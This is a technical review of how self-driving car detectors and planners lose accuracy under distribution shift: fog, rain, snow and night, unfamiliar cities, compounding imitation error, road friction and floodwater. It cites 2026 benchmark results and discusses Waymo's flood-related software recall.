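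Wang and colleagues found a large posterior drift with a fairly easy remedy. The detector usually found the car but drew the wrong box. An error in the position of another car's front end may do little harm when the self-driving car is following it, but matters more when the self-driving car is pulling in ahead of it. The datasets also differed in their lidars and weather, which probably explains some of the remaining loss of accuracy.

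### Scores in real bad weather in 2026

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They tested the detectors on ACDC, which contains real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Compared with clear weather, average scores fell by 0–3% in fog, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and 50–63% at night. The table gives the scores of YOLO11m, the best of the five in clear weather, with a required overlap of 50%.

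| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 83 | 83 | 78 | 84 | 65 |
| People | 64 | 57 | 49 | 58 | 42 |
| Trucks | 63 | 66 | 50 | 39 | 6 |
| Buses | 62 | 69 | 30 | 26 | 14 |
| Average | 68 | 69 | 52 | 52 | 32 |

The night average exaggerates the typical loss because it gives each class equal weight. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so the scores for buses and trucks are unreliable. For cars and people alone, the average falls by about 27%, which is still serious, particularly for pedestrians.

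The reassuring fog result doesn't show that fog is harmless, because the fog may have been thin or the labelled cars close. The study also compares clear images from one collection with bad-weather images from another. Without a clear-weather test on ACDC, nobody can tell how much of each change came from the weather and how much from different roads and cameras.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found a similar problem in lidar tests. They tested five detectors, trained on clear scans from Germany, on 4,100 labelled frames from snowy northern Michigan. The detectors scored higher in heavier snowfall. Removing the snowflakes from the scans raised the average score by 6.72 points, so falling snow did interfere with detection, but scores still rose with heavier snowfall.

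The cars in the heavy-snow frames were easier to detect because they returned more lidar points. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car makes it larger and scatters light back more evenly than shiny paint does, though they have not yet tested this. They compared lighter and heavier snowfall, so their results don't show that lidar works better in snow than in clear air. But the results cast doubt on studies that compare broad categories such as "light snow" and "heavy snow" without checking whether the cars in them are equally easy to detect.

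Dense fog remains poorly measured. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 7,527 real lidar frames that record the full strength of the returning light over time. Ordinary lidar processing keeps only the peaks, and in dense fog this discards most of the returns from objects. The extra data might let software detect some cars hidden by fog. So far, the real frames contain only artificial fog and nearby vehicles, and there are no detection scores yet.

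These experiments show what happens to a detector when its training data lacks the conditions it is tested in. None of the scores describes a Waymo or a Tesla. Both companies can train on their own recordings of bad weather, and their systems combine many images over time.

### Training on simulated weather

The most direct remedy is to add simulated bad weather to clear training images. For fog, software estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows, then blends the pixel with the brightness of the fog so that contrast falls with distance, as it does in real fog. The original bounding boxes still apply, so nobody has to label the images again.

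Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested simulated fog as training data using 270,000 Waymo images. On simulated fog with 150 metres' visibility, a detector trained on clear images scored 26.4, and one trained on simulated fog scored 31.9. But training on simulated fog did not help on 1,140 real foggy images from another dataset, where the clear-trained detector scored 6.5 and two detectors trained on simulated fog scored 6.3 and 5.9.

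The clear-trained detector had scored 33.5 on clear Waymo images, so simulated fog lowered its score by about 7 points. Real fog lowered it by 27, but those images came from a different region and a different camera, so much of the larger drop may not be due to fog.

Real examples made a far bigger difference. Training on about 800 of the real foggy images gave a score of 25.5 on a held-out portion of the rest. Training on simulated fog first and then real fog raised the score to between 25.7 and 26.7, but only when the researchers made the training adjustments ten times larger. At the usual setting, the simulated fog made the final detector slightly worse. People found the new simulation more realistic than an older one in 93% of comparisons, but the older one produced the highest score, 26.7.

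The same pattern appears with lidar in snow. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), a detector trained partly on real snow scans did much better on real snow than one trained only on clear-weather scans.

Another approach is to vary the training images without imitating any particular weather. Michaelis and colleagues repainted their training images in the textures of random paintings, which left the shapes intact but made texture useless for identifying objects. Training on both the original and repainted images raised the score on damaged images from 12.2 to 17.2, still less than half the score on clean images. Scores on real photographs rose much less, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night.

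### Adapting with unlabelled recordings

A company entering a snowy city can record thousands of hours of driving there long before people can label the recordings. Domain adaptation trains a detector on these unlabelled recordings and labelled ones from elsewhere.

Feature alignment is a method meant to reduce d in Ben-David's formula. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict from the detector's internal features whether an image came from the old setting or the new one. The detector learns both to find objects and to make the discriminator fail. If this works, the detector's features no longer depend on whether the scene is foggy.

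The features may match in the wrong way, so that a foggy van has the same features as a stretch of wall in clear weather. The discriminator would fail just as often, but λ would rise. Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026), in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, address a related problem in software that identifies the weather from a street image. They give the discriminator the predicted weather as well as the features, which encourages the network to match fog with fog and snow with snow.

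In self-labelling, the detector supplies its own training labels. The usual version keeps two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher draws boxes on an unlabelled image from the new setting.
2. The software keeps only the boxes with high confidence.
3. The student learns to reproduce those boxes from a blurred or recoloured version of the same image.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, and the process repeats.

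This works if the teacher's first boxes are mostly right. If the teacher never detects cyclists in snow, the student learns to miss them too.

Researchers commonly test both methods on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the German street scenes. Without adaptation, an older detector scores 35.1 in *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization* (2026), and another scores 35.9 in *JMT-YOLO* (2026). *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 32.0 for a 2018 alignment method to 53.1 for a 2024 method with self-labelling and 57.6 for its own method. By comparison, a detector trained on labelled foggy images scores 56.1 in *CGSA* (2026). The underlying detectors and fog levels vary between studies, but on this test adaptation seems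 to have closed most of the gap between unadapted detectors and those trained on labelled foggy images.

Better detectors may also have closed the gap. *FogTTA* (2026) adapts a recent detector, RF-DETR, to fog while it is running. The adapted detector also reaches 57.6, but with training only in clear weather, it already scored 56.1 before adaptation. Some of the apparent progress in adaptation since 2018 may therefore come from starting with weak detectors.

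Foggy Cityscapes is also an easy case because the streets and the camera stay the same. Adapting to a different camera is harder. In *JMT-YOLO*, adaptation from KITTI to Cityscapes raises the score for cars by only 2.7 points, from 58.3 to 61.0.

### Large pretrained vision models

A small detector trained on one city's sunny streets learns from a narrow range of scenes. Large vision models learn from enormous image collections, often without human labels. One common method trains the network to produce matching features for two altered versions of a photograph, such as different crops. Colour and lighting can differ between the versions, so the network has to rely more on shape and content.

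In *DINOv3* (2025), researchers froze a model of this kind with 7 billion parameters and trained only a small detector on top of it. The detector scored about 66 on a standard test of everyday images and clearly outperformed earlier detectors on a version with unusual styles and conditions. *The Constant Eye* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, compares features from the same street scene as its appearance changes. DINOv3's features for a given spot vary much less than those of a conventional network.

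Such a model may be too slow to run in a car, but it can label recordings in advance to train a smaller detector. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander, 2025) replaces the usual teacher with a detector built on the frozen DINOv2 model, and also trains the student to match DINOv2's features. This method beat the previous best by 7.6 points in adapting from Cityscapes to BDD100K, and by 2.3 points on Foggy Cityscapes.

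Zhang and colleagues then improved the match between the large model's features and the student's. On real images from ACDC, their method beat the 2025 method by 9.5 points in rain, 6.3 in snow and 4.0 in fog, but by only 1.9 at night, when unadapted detectors lose the most. Each condition had about 100 test images, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

The improvement over an ordinary detector can be much larger. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026), a large model, SAM3, labelled real drives in varied weather and light, and a small detector learned from those labels. Its average score rose by 16 points to 50.2, with gains of 29 points in motorway fog and 33 in direct sunlight on residential streets. Some of this improvement may come from the detector's familiarity with the routes and the camera. The detector still makes many errors at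 this score, and the study concludes that cameras still need help from other sensors.

Combining sensors does not remove the gap either. *DinoRADE* (2026) adds DINOv3's image features to radar and scores 51 for pedestrians in fog. The image features help most in good weather, which is consistent with fog removing detail that no pretrained model can restore.

These models probably generalise well partly because their training images already include fog, snow and foreign streets, so fewer conditions are unfamiliar to them. A detector may still fail in a condition missing from even a very large training set.

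### Recognising unfamiliar input

Software could at least flag the scenes a detector is likely to get wrong, but the detector's own confidence can be a badly misleading signal for this. A network typically adds up the evidence for an object into a number z and converts it into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−z). If z is 3, the confidence is 95%, and if z is 6, it is 99.8%. Training makes z sensible for images like those in the training data, but z can take almost any value for other images. The network may therefore mistake a strange pattern of glare for a car with very high confidence.

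When fog hides a car, the detector may confidently report that nothing is there, because it has learned from clear images that a smooth grey patch is road or sky.

Mahin and colleagues measured how closely detectors' confidence matched the share of their boxes that were correct. For DETR, the average gap was 44 percentage points in clear weather and 58 at night. For YOLO11m, it was about 2 points in clear weather and 1 at night, so its confidence remained reliable. But this measure covers only the boxes a detector draws, not the objects it misses. At night, YOLO11m missed 64% of the people in the images.

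Another approach checks the whole image. Engineers store the network's internal features for the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them. Beyond a chosen distance, the software treats the scene as unfamiliar and the car can slow down. However, this distance does not show whether the detector is wrong. A foggy image may be far from the training data even though fog barely affected detection in Mahin and colleagues' test. A detector trained on German data might also get an American car's length wrong even if the car's rear looks entirely familiar.

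*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead changes the confidence threshold to suit the weather. A lower threshold in fog recovers some faint objects but also causes more false alarms. The study sets each threshold to limit the expected share of missed objects. In a standard version of this technique, engineers with 100 labelled foggy images who want to miss no more than 20% of objects on average choose a threshold that misses at most 19.2% in those images. The small margin allows for the limited sample.

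A lower detection threshold cannot recover an object that left no trace in the image. The limit on misses also holds only if the fog on the road resembles the fog in the labelled images, and labelled images of fog are scarce. Foggy Driving, one of the test sets of real fog, has only 101 images.

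## How learned driving decisions change with the scene

Many planners, and most end-to-end models, learn by copying recorded human driving, so a car can choose a bad path or speed in an unfamiliar scene even when it detects every object.

### Learning to copy a human driver

In imitation learning, the model's input at each moment is a set of camera images or, for a separate planner, a map with the positions of nearby road users. The model is trained to predict the path the driver took over the next few seconds, usually stored as a series of points. The loss measures how far the model's predicted points are from the driver's.

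Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving give a model few examples of a car that has drifted half a metre towards the kerb and has to come back. A model that steers slightly wrong soon reaches such a position. Its next decision is likely to be worse because the position is unfamiliar, and the car drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error. The model's own driving causes this distribution shift, so it can happen on a clear day on the recorded streets.

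Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how fast such errors can add up in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the model makes T decisions in a row, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and let e be the chance that it departs from the driver's choice in the situations the driver met. The model's expected total penalty then exceeds the driver's by at most T²e. T is squared because the model has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake could spoil up to T decisions.

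Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that the limit on the extra cost is much lower if the model also trains on the situations its own driving leads to. If its error rate in those situations is e, and one mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert drives from then on, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTe, or Te when u is 1.

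One minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives T = 600. If e is 0.0001, a limit of T²e is 36, which allows the equivalent of 36 completely wrong decisions a minute. A limit of Te is 0.06, which allows the equivalent of about one every 17 minutes.

Both figures are upper bounds, not forecasts. Even a model that never recovered from its first mistake would average only about 18 wrong decisions a minute, and one that usually steered back would make far fewer. The T²e limit also rises to 144 if the model makes 20 decisions a second with the same e, although the car need not drive any worse. The lower limit depends on the car being able to recover from mistakes. If a single mistake can put it in front of a lorry, u may be as large as T, and the lower limit loses its advantage.

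DAgger, a training method developed by Ross and colleagues, collects the missing examples. The model drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the model gets into, and the model trains on the old and new examples together before the cycle repeats. They tested DAgger on video games, including a racing game, where a crash does no harm. On a public road, the model's mistake could cause a collision, and old recordings don't show what the driver would have done half a metre further left. Developers therefore often create artificial examples of recovery or use reinforcement learning, which is reward-based training in simulation.

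### How far planners drift

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured compounding error by adding random errors to a simulated car's steering and acceleration. Some errors were independent from one moment to the next, while others persisted for about half a second, as the push of a crosswind might. The table gives scores out of 100 for safety, rule-following, progress and comfort at the strongest error setting.

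| Planner | Method | No added errors | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84 | 52 | 43 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 63 | 53 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, then hand-written rules | 93 | 68 | 63 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 93 | 76 | 70 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 94 | 88 | 87 |

At any moment, the persistent errors were typically half as large as the independent ones, but they did more damage because they kept pushing the car in the same direction. In one run, a car driven by Diffusion Planner drifted from the middle of its lane over several seconds and then crossed into oncoming traffic.

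CaRL's training included the results of its own mistakes, so its small drop in performance fits Ross and Bagnell's analysis. But its training reward also closely resembles the benchmark's score, and results from a single planner aren't enough to determine how much of the advantage came from reinforcement learning. The added errors were a stress test and did not imitate any particular car's hardware.

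### Copying the wrong signal

A model can also match the recordings almost perfectly by relying on a signal that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. This is called causal confusion.

Suppose the model's inputs include the car's speed, and a recorded driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. At ten decisions a second, the driver stays still in 299 of 300 decisions. The rule "if stationary, stay stationary" is therefore right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignores the traffic light. On the road, a model that had learned this rule would stop at a red light and stay there after it turned green.

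As with the detector that relied on shadows, more recordings of the same kind would not help. The model needs examples in which the two signals conflict, such as a car that has wrongly stayed stopped at a green light, and each example must include the correct action. DAgger produces such examples. Removing speed from the inputs would also block the shortcut, but the model needs speed to plan its braking.

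Canevaro and colleagues list causal confusion among the weaknesses of imitation planners. In their tests, Diffusion Planner once froze on an empty road. Causal confusion could produce this behaviour, but they did not test for the cause.

### Changing the weather and nothing else

Camera images contain many more shortcuts that a driving model can learn, such as the colour of dry tarmac. Recordings from a rainy city are a poor test of whether a model relies on them, because the streets differ as well as the weather. *The Constant Eye*, from February 2026, separates the effects of streets and weather with a benchmark called navdream.

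Flux, an image-generating model, repainted 2,304 recorded scenes in ten styles. Six of the styles resemble road conditions: heavy rain, heavy snow, light dust, sunrise, sunset and dappled shade. The other four are motion blur, digital noise, vintage photography and toy-like computer-game graphics. The roads, cars and pedestrians stay almost exactly where they were, so any drop in driving performance comes from the change in appearance.

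The researchers tested three end-to-end planners that use only cameras. LTF outputs one path directly, DiffusionDrive refines noisy versions of 20 typical paths, and GTRS-Dense picks the best path from a large fixed list. The score, out of 100, starts with an average for progress, safety margins, lane-keeping and comfort. This average is then multiplied by penalties for collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights.

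Each planner had three versions. The first was the standard model, the second also trained on scenes repainted in five of the styles, and the third processed images with DINOv3, the large pretrained vision model described earlier. The table gives their scores on the original images and on the five styles that no version had trained on.

| Planner | Standard | Trained on repainted scenes | With frozen DINOv3 |
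|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

The standard planners' overall scores fell by 6% to 10%, but those drops understate the danger. LTF's collision-avoidance score fell from 97.8 to 94.7, so its shortfall from a perfect 100 more than doubled. LTF also left the road more often. GTRS-Dense lost points mainly by making less progress, which is usually safer than colliding or leaving the road.

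DINOv3 reduced the loss to about 1% or less, as long as its weights stayed frozen during training. In a separate comparison using a smaller DINOv3 model, the frozen and fine-tuned versions of LTF both scored 86.4 on the original images, but on repainted images the frozen version scored 84.5 and the fine-tuned version scored 79.9. Pretraining alone therefore gave limited protection, apparently because fine-tuning fitted the image network to the look of the training recordings.

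These results cannot be used to estimate losses in real storms. Real snow hides lane markings and lengthens braking distances, but navdream still treats the original path as correct. Flux may also have altered small details that matter, and some of the styles never occur on a road. The planners made only one four-second plan for each scene, so their mistakes could not compound.

### From Boston to Singapore

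A move to a new city changes appearance, road layout and driving customs. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an end-to-end model on recordings from Boston and tested it on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. "Zero-shot" means the model had no training in the new city. When the model used Swin, a standard image network, the average distance between its path and the human driver's rose from 0.60 to 5.86 metres, and the collision rate rose about 19-fold. When it was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, the distance grew by only 28%.

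Naeinian and colleagues suggest that models trained on right-hand traffic are poorly suited to Singapore. But both moves switch the side of the road that cars drive on, so the switch alone cannot explain why one was so much worse.

Replacing Swin with an image network pretrained on unlabelled driving images removed most of the loss. The move to Singapore then increased the distance by only 20%, and the collision rate fell by a quarter. Both networks were tested with the same road layout and side of the road, so most of Swin's loss must have come from how it processed the images. However, the pretraining images came from nuScenes, which covers both cities, so the better network may already have been trained on images of Singapore's streets.

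Swin's tenfold loss also looks unusual. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), SparseDrive, a model trained in Boston, had an error of 0.61 metres in Boston and roughly double that, 1.06 to 1.32 metres, in three districts of Singapore. Adjusting the model during the test reduced the Singapore errors to between 0.90 and 1.25 metres. Naeinian and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may have affected their ratios. In June 2026, they revised the abstract of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and left out the ratios.

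In another test, with four cities, the amount of training data poorly predicted how well a model would transfer. With a standard image network, a model trained on 12 hours from Boston averaged 56.8 out of 100 in the other cities. This was the best result of the four, although Las Vegas supplied six times as many hours. A model trained on Singapore's six hours averaged 48.9.

### Vision-language models in a new city

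A vision-language model is a large network trained on images and text together. When used as a planner, it takes camera images and text that includes the car's recent movements, and outputs the car's future path. Broad pretraining might help such a model in a new city.

In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (November 2026), Cui, Liu and colleagues tested this on three fairly small models, with 1.6 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on driving in one city and tested it in another. The table shows the average error in metres before any adaptation.

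| Model | Boston (trained) | Singapore (new) | Pittsburgh (trained) | Miami (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 1.96 | 4.51 | 1.87 | 5.12 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.17 | 5.02 | 1.81 | 4.95 |
| PaliGemma2 | 1.82 | 4.45 | 2.40 | 4.72 |

The errors at least roughly doubled in every case, so pretraining did not solve the problem. Moving from Pittsburgh to Miami hurt performance about as much as moving from Boston to Singapore, even though only the move to Singapore changes which side of the road cars drive on. The Pittsburgh models had only 858 training examples, which may have made them unusually sensitive to a change of city.

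To find where the problem arises in the models, Cui and colleagues paired similar scenes from Boston and Singapore. They copied the internal values for either the image or the text from one layer of the Boston run into the Singapore run, and measured how far the predicted path moved. Image values had the most effect in the earliest layers of all three models. Text values mattered more in the middle layers of LFM2-VL and Qwen2-VL, but not in any layer of PaliGemma2.

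This evidence is weaker than it looks. The scenes in each pair matched on only three numbers, so a path may have moved because the scenes differed in other ways. Cui and colleagues also state that 100 pairs are enough to estimate each result to within about 0.6 metres, but for their figures the formula they cite gives 20 × √(ln 40 ÷ 200), or about 2.7 metres, which exceeds the whole range of results. The formula assumes the worst case, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller. The pattern also hardly changed on the second pair of cities, which is better support for it.

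The repair method aligns image features between the cities in the layers where images matter most, retrains small added parts where text matters most, and leaves the other layers unchanged. It reduced the errors in Singapore by 6% to 8%, but for two of the three models the gap between the cities widened because the error in Boston fell by more. The results for Miami conflict, with one table listing the repaired Qwen2-VL's error as 4.98 metres, slightly worse than before, and another listing it as 4.22.

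### Appearance, layout or local custom

Canevaro and colleagues tested planners on scenes from new cities. The planners received maps and exact object positions instead of images, so the cities' appearance could not affect their decisions. They came from a benchmark built on American and Singaporean driving. The new test had 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than the benchmark.

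PlanTF's score fell from 84 to 34, Diffusion Planner's from 90 to 37 and PLUTO's from 93 to 37. CaRL again did best, though its score fell from 94 to 73. Diffusion Planner caused a collision in 21% of the scenes and CaRL in 11%. The recorded human drivers caused no collisions, and their score fell from 96 on the original benchmark to 91.

Brittleness explains only part of this loss. PDM-Closed uses hand-written rules and never trained on recordings, yet its score fell from 93 to 48, mostly because it made little progress, so the new scenes must be harder as well as unfamiliar. German customs do not explain the losses well, since Diffusion Planner scored lower in San Francisco (37) than in the German town of Sindelfingen (49).

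Switching to the other side of the road doesn't necessarily make a learned policy worse. *TerraZero* (2026) trained a policy entirely by self-play, in which simulated cars practise against one another without human examples. Trained only on American maps, the policy scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. It had evidently learned to follow the direction of the lanes, whichever side they were on.

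Imitation may make it harder for a driving policy to adapt to a new city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a policy that first copied Boston drivers and then practised by self-play. It did much worse in Singapore after practising on Boston's streets than after practising on Singapore's map. It may have kept habits from the Boston drivers, or practice in a single city may not have been varied enough.

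No experiment changes appearance, layout and custom separately for the same planner, but together the results suggest that road layout and dense, complicated traffic reduce performance the most. Changing appearance alone lowered the standard planners' performance by up to 10% in navdream, and using a frozen image model removed most of that loss. The imitation planners lost about 60% in the new cities without any change in appearance. Appearance can still matter most for a model with a poor image network, as Swin's result shows. The evidence that custom causes problems is weakest, at least for which side of the road cars drive on. The tests provide much less evidence about subtler customs, such as how readily drivers give way.

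### From simulated tests to real roads

Most of the city tests are open-loop, meaning they compare the model's path with a recorded one and never let the model drive. These tests cannot show how errors compound, and they count safe alternatives as mistakes, such as passing a parked van on a slightly different line from the human driver.

In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move a simulated car, but the other traffic may be unrealistic. Cars that repeat their recorded movements cannot brake for a simulated car that arrives a second later than the human driver did. When Canevaro and colleagues made the other vehicles react, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 37 to 63. A simulation can also be too easy if it is built from recordings made from a car, because they omit anyone who was hidden from that car. A simulated car that takes a different path may then drive through a space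 where a pedestrian was standing. Canevaro and colleagues avoided this by using drone recordings.

Scores also depend on the benchmark's rules. The human drivers in the new cities scored only about 65 under the original benchmark's limits, because the rules counted some safe manoeuvres as violations. Canevaro and colleagues relaxed the limits, which raised the human score to about 90. A planner's score is therefore more useful for comparing planners on the same scenes than for estimating how often one would crash.

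*RoCA* (2025) adds a module to an end-to-end model that predicts a path and how uncertain it is. Conference slides for *RoCA* (2026) give some direct evidence on the move from simulated to real images. ORION, a model trained in simulation, had an average error of 0.98 metres on real recordings. The module reduced this to 0.68 metres without further training, to 0.52 after adaptation to unlabelled real recordings, and to 0.44 with labelled ones. Skills learned in simulation therefore carried over in part, and real data removed much of the remaining error. But this was again an open-loop test.

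Tests of adaptation to bad weather can leave out the difficulty of sensing through it. *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) reports safer driving in simulated bad weather from a language model that receives its past decisions and their scores. In the paper's example, the model also receives a written description of the weather and the car's exact position, so it does not have to work these out through rain.

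None of these experiments put a car on a public road, and most of the city tests allow no preparation for the new city. A company that tests in a city before opening there, as Waymo does, can train on recordings from those streets. Its cars' performance should therefore drop less than in the zero-shot tests, although the recordings may still contain few examples of flooded roads or new roadworks.

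## Floods, ice and roadworks

Ice, floodwater and roadworks change the road. A self-driving car may detect every object around it and still get into trouble, because it also has to judge how slippery the surface is, how deep the water is, or what a row of cones means.

### Grip and stopping distance

The grip between tyres and road limits how hard a car can brake or turn. Engineers describe it with the friction coefficient, µ, which is the largest horizontal force the tyres can produce divided by the weight on them. A car braking with all its grip decelerates at µg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second every second), so it stops from a speed v in a distance of v²/(2µg).

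At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, the braking distance is about 23 metres on a dry road with a µ of 0.7 and 163 metres on ice with a µ of 0.1. If the brakes take half a second to act, the car travels another 9 metres before it starts to slow. Grip also limits the speed in a bend of radius r to √(µgr). The table shows the results of both formulas for typical values of µ.

| Surface | µ | Braking distance from 40 mph | Highest speed in a bend of 50 m radius |
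|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 23 m | 41 mph |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 33 m | 35 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 65 m | 25 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 163 m | 16 mph |

Hills make ice worse. On a 10% downhill slope with a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.1, full braking only balances the pull of gravity, so a moving car does not slow down.

Driving slowly helps a great deal because braking distance increases with the square of the speed. A car travelling at 15 mph can stop on ice in 23 metres. But the planner has to choose that speed before the car needs to brake, so it needs an early estimate of the friction coefficient, µ.

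### Why a car often learns the grip only by braking

When a car brakes, the surface of its tyres moves slightly more slowly than the car itself. Engineers call the difference slip, and a car can calculate it from its wheel speeds and its speed over the ground. In gentle braking, a given amount of slip produces much the same braking force on many surfaces. Clear differences appear only as the tyres approach the limit of their grip.

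Ordinary driving therefore gives only a lower limit on grip. If a car slows by 1 metre per second every second without its wheels starting to lock, µ is at least 0.1, which is true of every surface in the table. If the wheels do start to lock at that deceleration, µ is about 0.1 and the car is on ice. Anti-lock brakes detect this reliably, but only once the car is braking to stop. Suppose the planner assumes a dry road, and the car starts braking from 40 mph when it is 25 metres from a stationary lorry. On ice, the car would hit the lorry at about 37 mph.

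A car can test the grip earlier by braking firmly for a moment when nobody is close behind. But the result applies only to the stretch of road under the tyres, and a bridge 100 metres further on may have frozen while the rest of the road is wet.

Cameras and infrared sensors can check the road ahead for snow, water or ice. The software can combine their readings with the air temperature, the forecast and reports of wheel slip from other cars. ROADVIEW's test car, for example, used a learned estimate of slipperiness to help set its speed limit. Such estimates are indirect, and a thin layer of clear ice can look just like a wet road. A learned estimator may also misjudge surfaces missing from its training data, which is one reason developers test in winter.

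The planner also has to decide what to do with an uncertain estimate, a choice that human drivers face too and often get wrong. Suppose a cold road has a 95% chance of being wet, with a µ of 0.5, and a 5% chance of being icy, with a µ of 0.1. The average µ of 0.48 gives a braking distance of 34 metres from 40 mph, but the car needs 163 metres if the road is icy. To be sure of stopping within the wet-road distance, it would have to drive at 18 mph, which is slower than necessary 19 times out of 20.

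### Why floodwater is hard to judge

At high speed, water can reduce a car's grip by building up under the tyres and lifting them off the road, which is called aquaplaning. Deep water also reduces grip by lifting the whole car. A 2,200-kilogram car that is 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide floats when the water is roughly 25 centimetres above its underside, provided little water leaks in. At half that height, the tyres carry only half the car's weight and have half their usual grip, so a current may push the car sideways.

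Sensors can detect water more easily than they can measure its depth. A camera mostly records reflections and muddy water, while a lidar pulse may bounce off the surface away from the sensor. The car can look for indirect signs of depth, such as a hidden kerb or water halfway up a parked car's wheels. With a map of the road's height, it could also compare the height at the water's edge with the lowest point of the road. If the edge is 100 metres above sea level and the road dips to 99.4, still water would be 60 centimetres deep at the lowest point. This method fails if the flood has washed part of the road away.

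### The San Antonio flood and the recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The Miami Herald reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt. Electrek counted two flood incidents in San Antonio within two weeks.

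Waymo's Safety Board decided on 24 April to recall the software in 3,791 vehicles, all of its cars that could drive without a human. The stated defect is that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo, says more directly that the cars may "slow and then drive into standing water".

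This wording rules out the simplest explanation, that the sensors missed the water. The failure came later, in how the software interpreted the water or responded to it, but the recall report leaves the cause blank. The software may have classified the water as probably shallow. Or it may have classified it as dangerous but given more weight to the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road. The defect is limited to higher-speed roads, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, although a faster car also has less time to assess the water.

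Slowing down works in shallow water, but in deep water it only delays the damage. A planner that just slows the car as uncertainty rises will therefore handle puddles well but may still drive into a creek. It also needs a threshold for stopping. If losing the car is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop once the chance that the water is too deep reaches one in 1,000.

A threshold that low would also make the car stop for a lot of harmless water. Traffic Technology Today describes a Waymo that stalled because of water on an Austin road in early May, while human drivers in the next lane got through easily, according to witnesses. If the software stopped the car, it may have made the opposite mistake from the one in San Antonio, though the water may also have been deeper in the Waymo's lane.

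### Limits that depend on the forecast

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain from 20 April, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The cars therefore encounter fewer floods, but the change does not improve how they respond to one. In May, a Waymo spokesperson told ABC7 News that the company was also working on "additional software safeguards" (*Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026). In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, but Waymo does not appear to have published one since.

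On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert or Waymo's internal triggers had taken effect. Waymo said the car encountered a flooded road and came to a complete stop. It is unclear from that statement whether the car drove into the water or stopped at the edge and the water rose around it.

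Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in another Waymo that got stuck three times, which turned a 20-minute trip into two and a half hours. According to The Washington Times (2026), Knudsen said the car passed one pool of water but slowed less than expected before hitting a second, which was not especially deep. A passenger's impression of speed is weak evidence, but the behavior Knudsen described resembles the defect in the recall.

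Waymo later said that only one car in Atlanta had needed recovery and that the storm had delayed "a handful" of others. It suspended the Atlanta service for a week, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, and paused service in four Texas cities because storms were forecast. In *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that a pause was right in the short term, but that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

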